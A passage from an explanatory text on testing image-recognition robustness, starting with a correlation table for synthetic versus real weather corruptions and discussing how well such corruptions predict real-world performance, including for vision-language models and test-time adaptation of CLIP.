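| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues take the overall correlation of 0.759 as support for testing with synthetic images. They do not subtract the performance that ordinary accuracy would predict, so part of the correlation may reflect that better networks do better on all tests. The result is therefore compatible with Taori and colleagues' finding.

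The separate correlations are more useful to a tester. Synthetic brightness explained only about 7% of the variation in scores at night, which is unsurprising because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, and night scenes also contain headlights, reflections and deep shadow. A similar name or appearance does not reliably show which corruption will predict scores in a real condition. Synthetic snow predicted scores in real snow well although the two look different to people, and pictures overlaid with frost predicted scores in real fog better than synthetic fog did.

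Many current systems are vision-language models, which take both images and text. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes them as fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their huge training sets contain many such images. This fits Taori and colleagues' finding about varied training data, but it makes common corruptions an easier test. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 14 corruptions in which robustness and accuracy were only weakly correlated, so a tester cannot assume that the most accurate model is also the most robust.

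Success on natural changes does not guarantee success on synthetic ones either. *Uniformity First* (2025) examines methods that adjust a model such as CLIP, which matches pictures with text, while it is in use. Methods that adapted well to natural changes, such as drawings in place of photographs, made the model worse on corrupted images. The paper attributes this to corruption leaving less information in the model's internal representation of a picture, which adjusting the representation cannot restore. Rotation and shear remove much less information than heavy noise does, so the failures and remedies in these studies may not apply to a tilted object.
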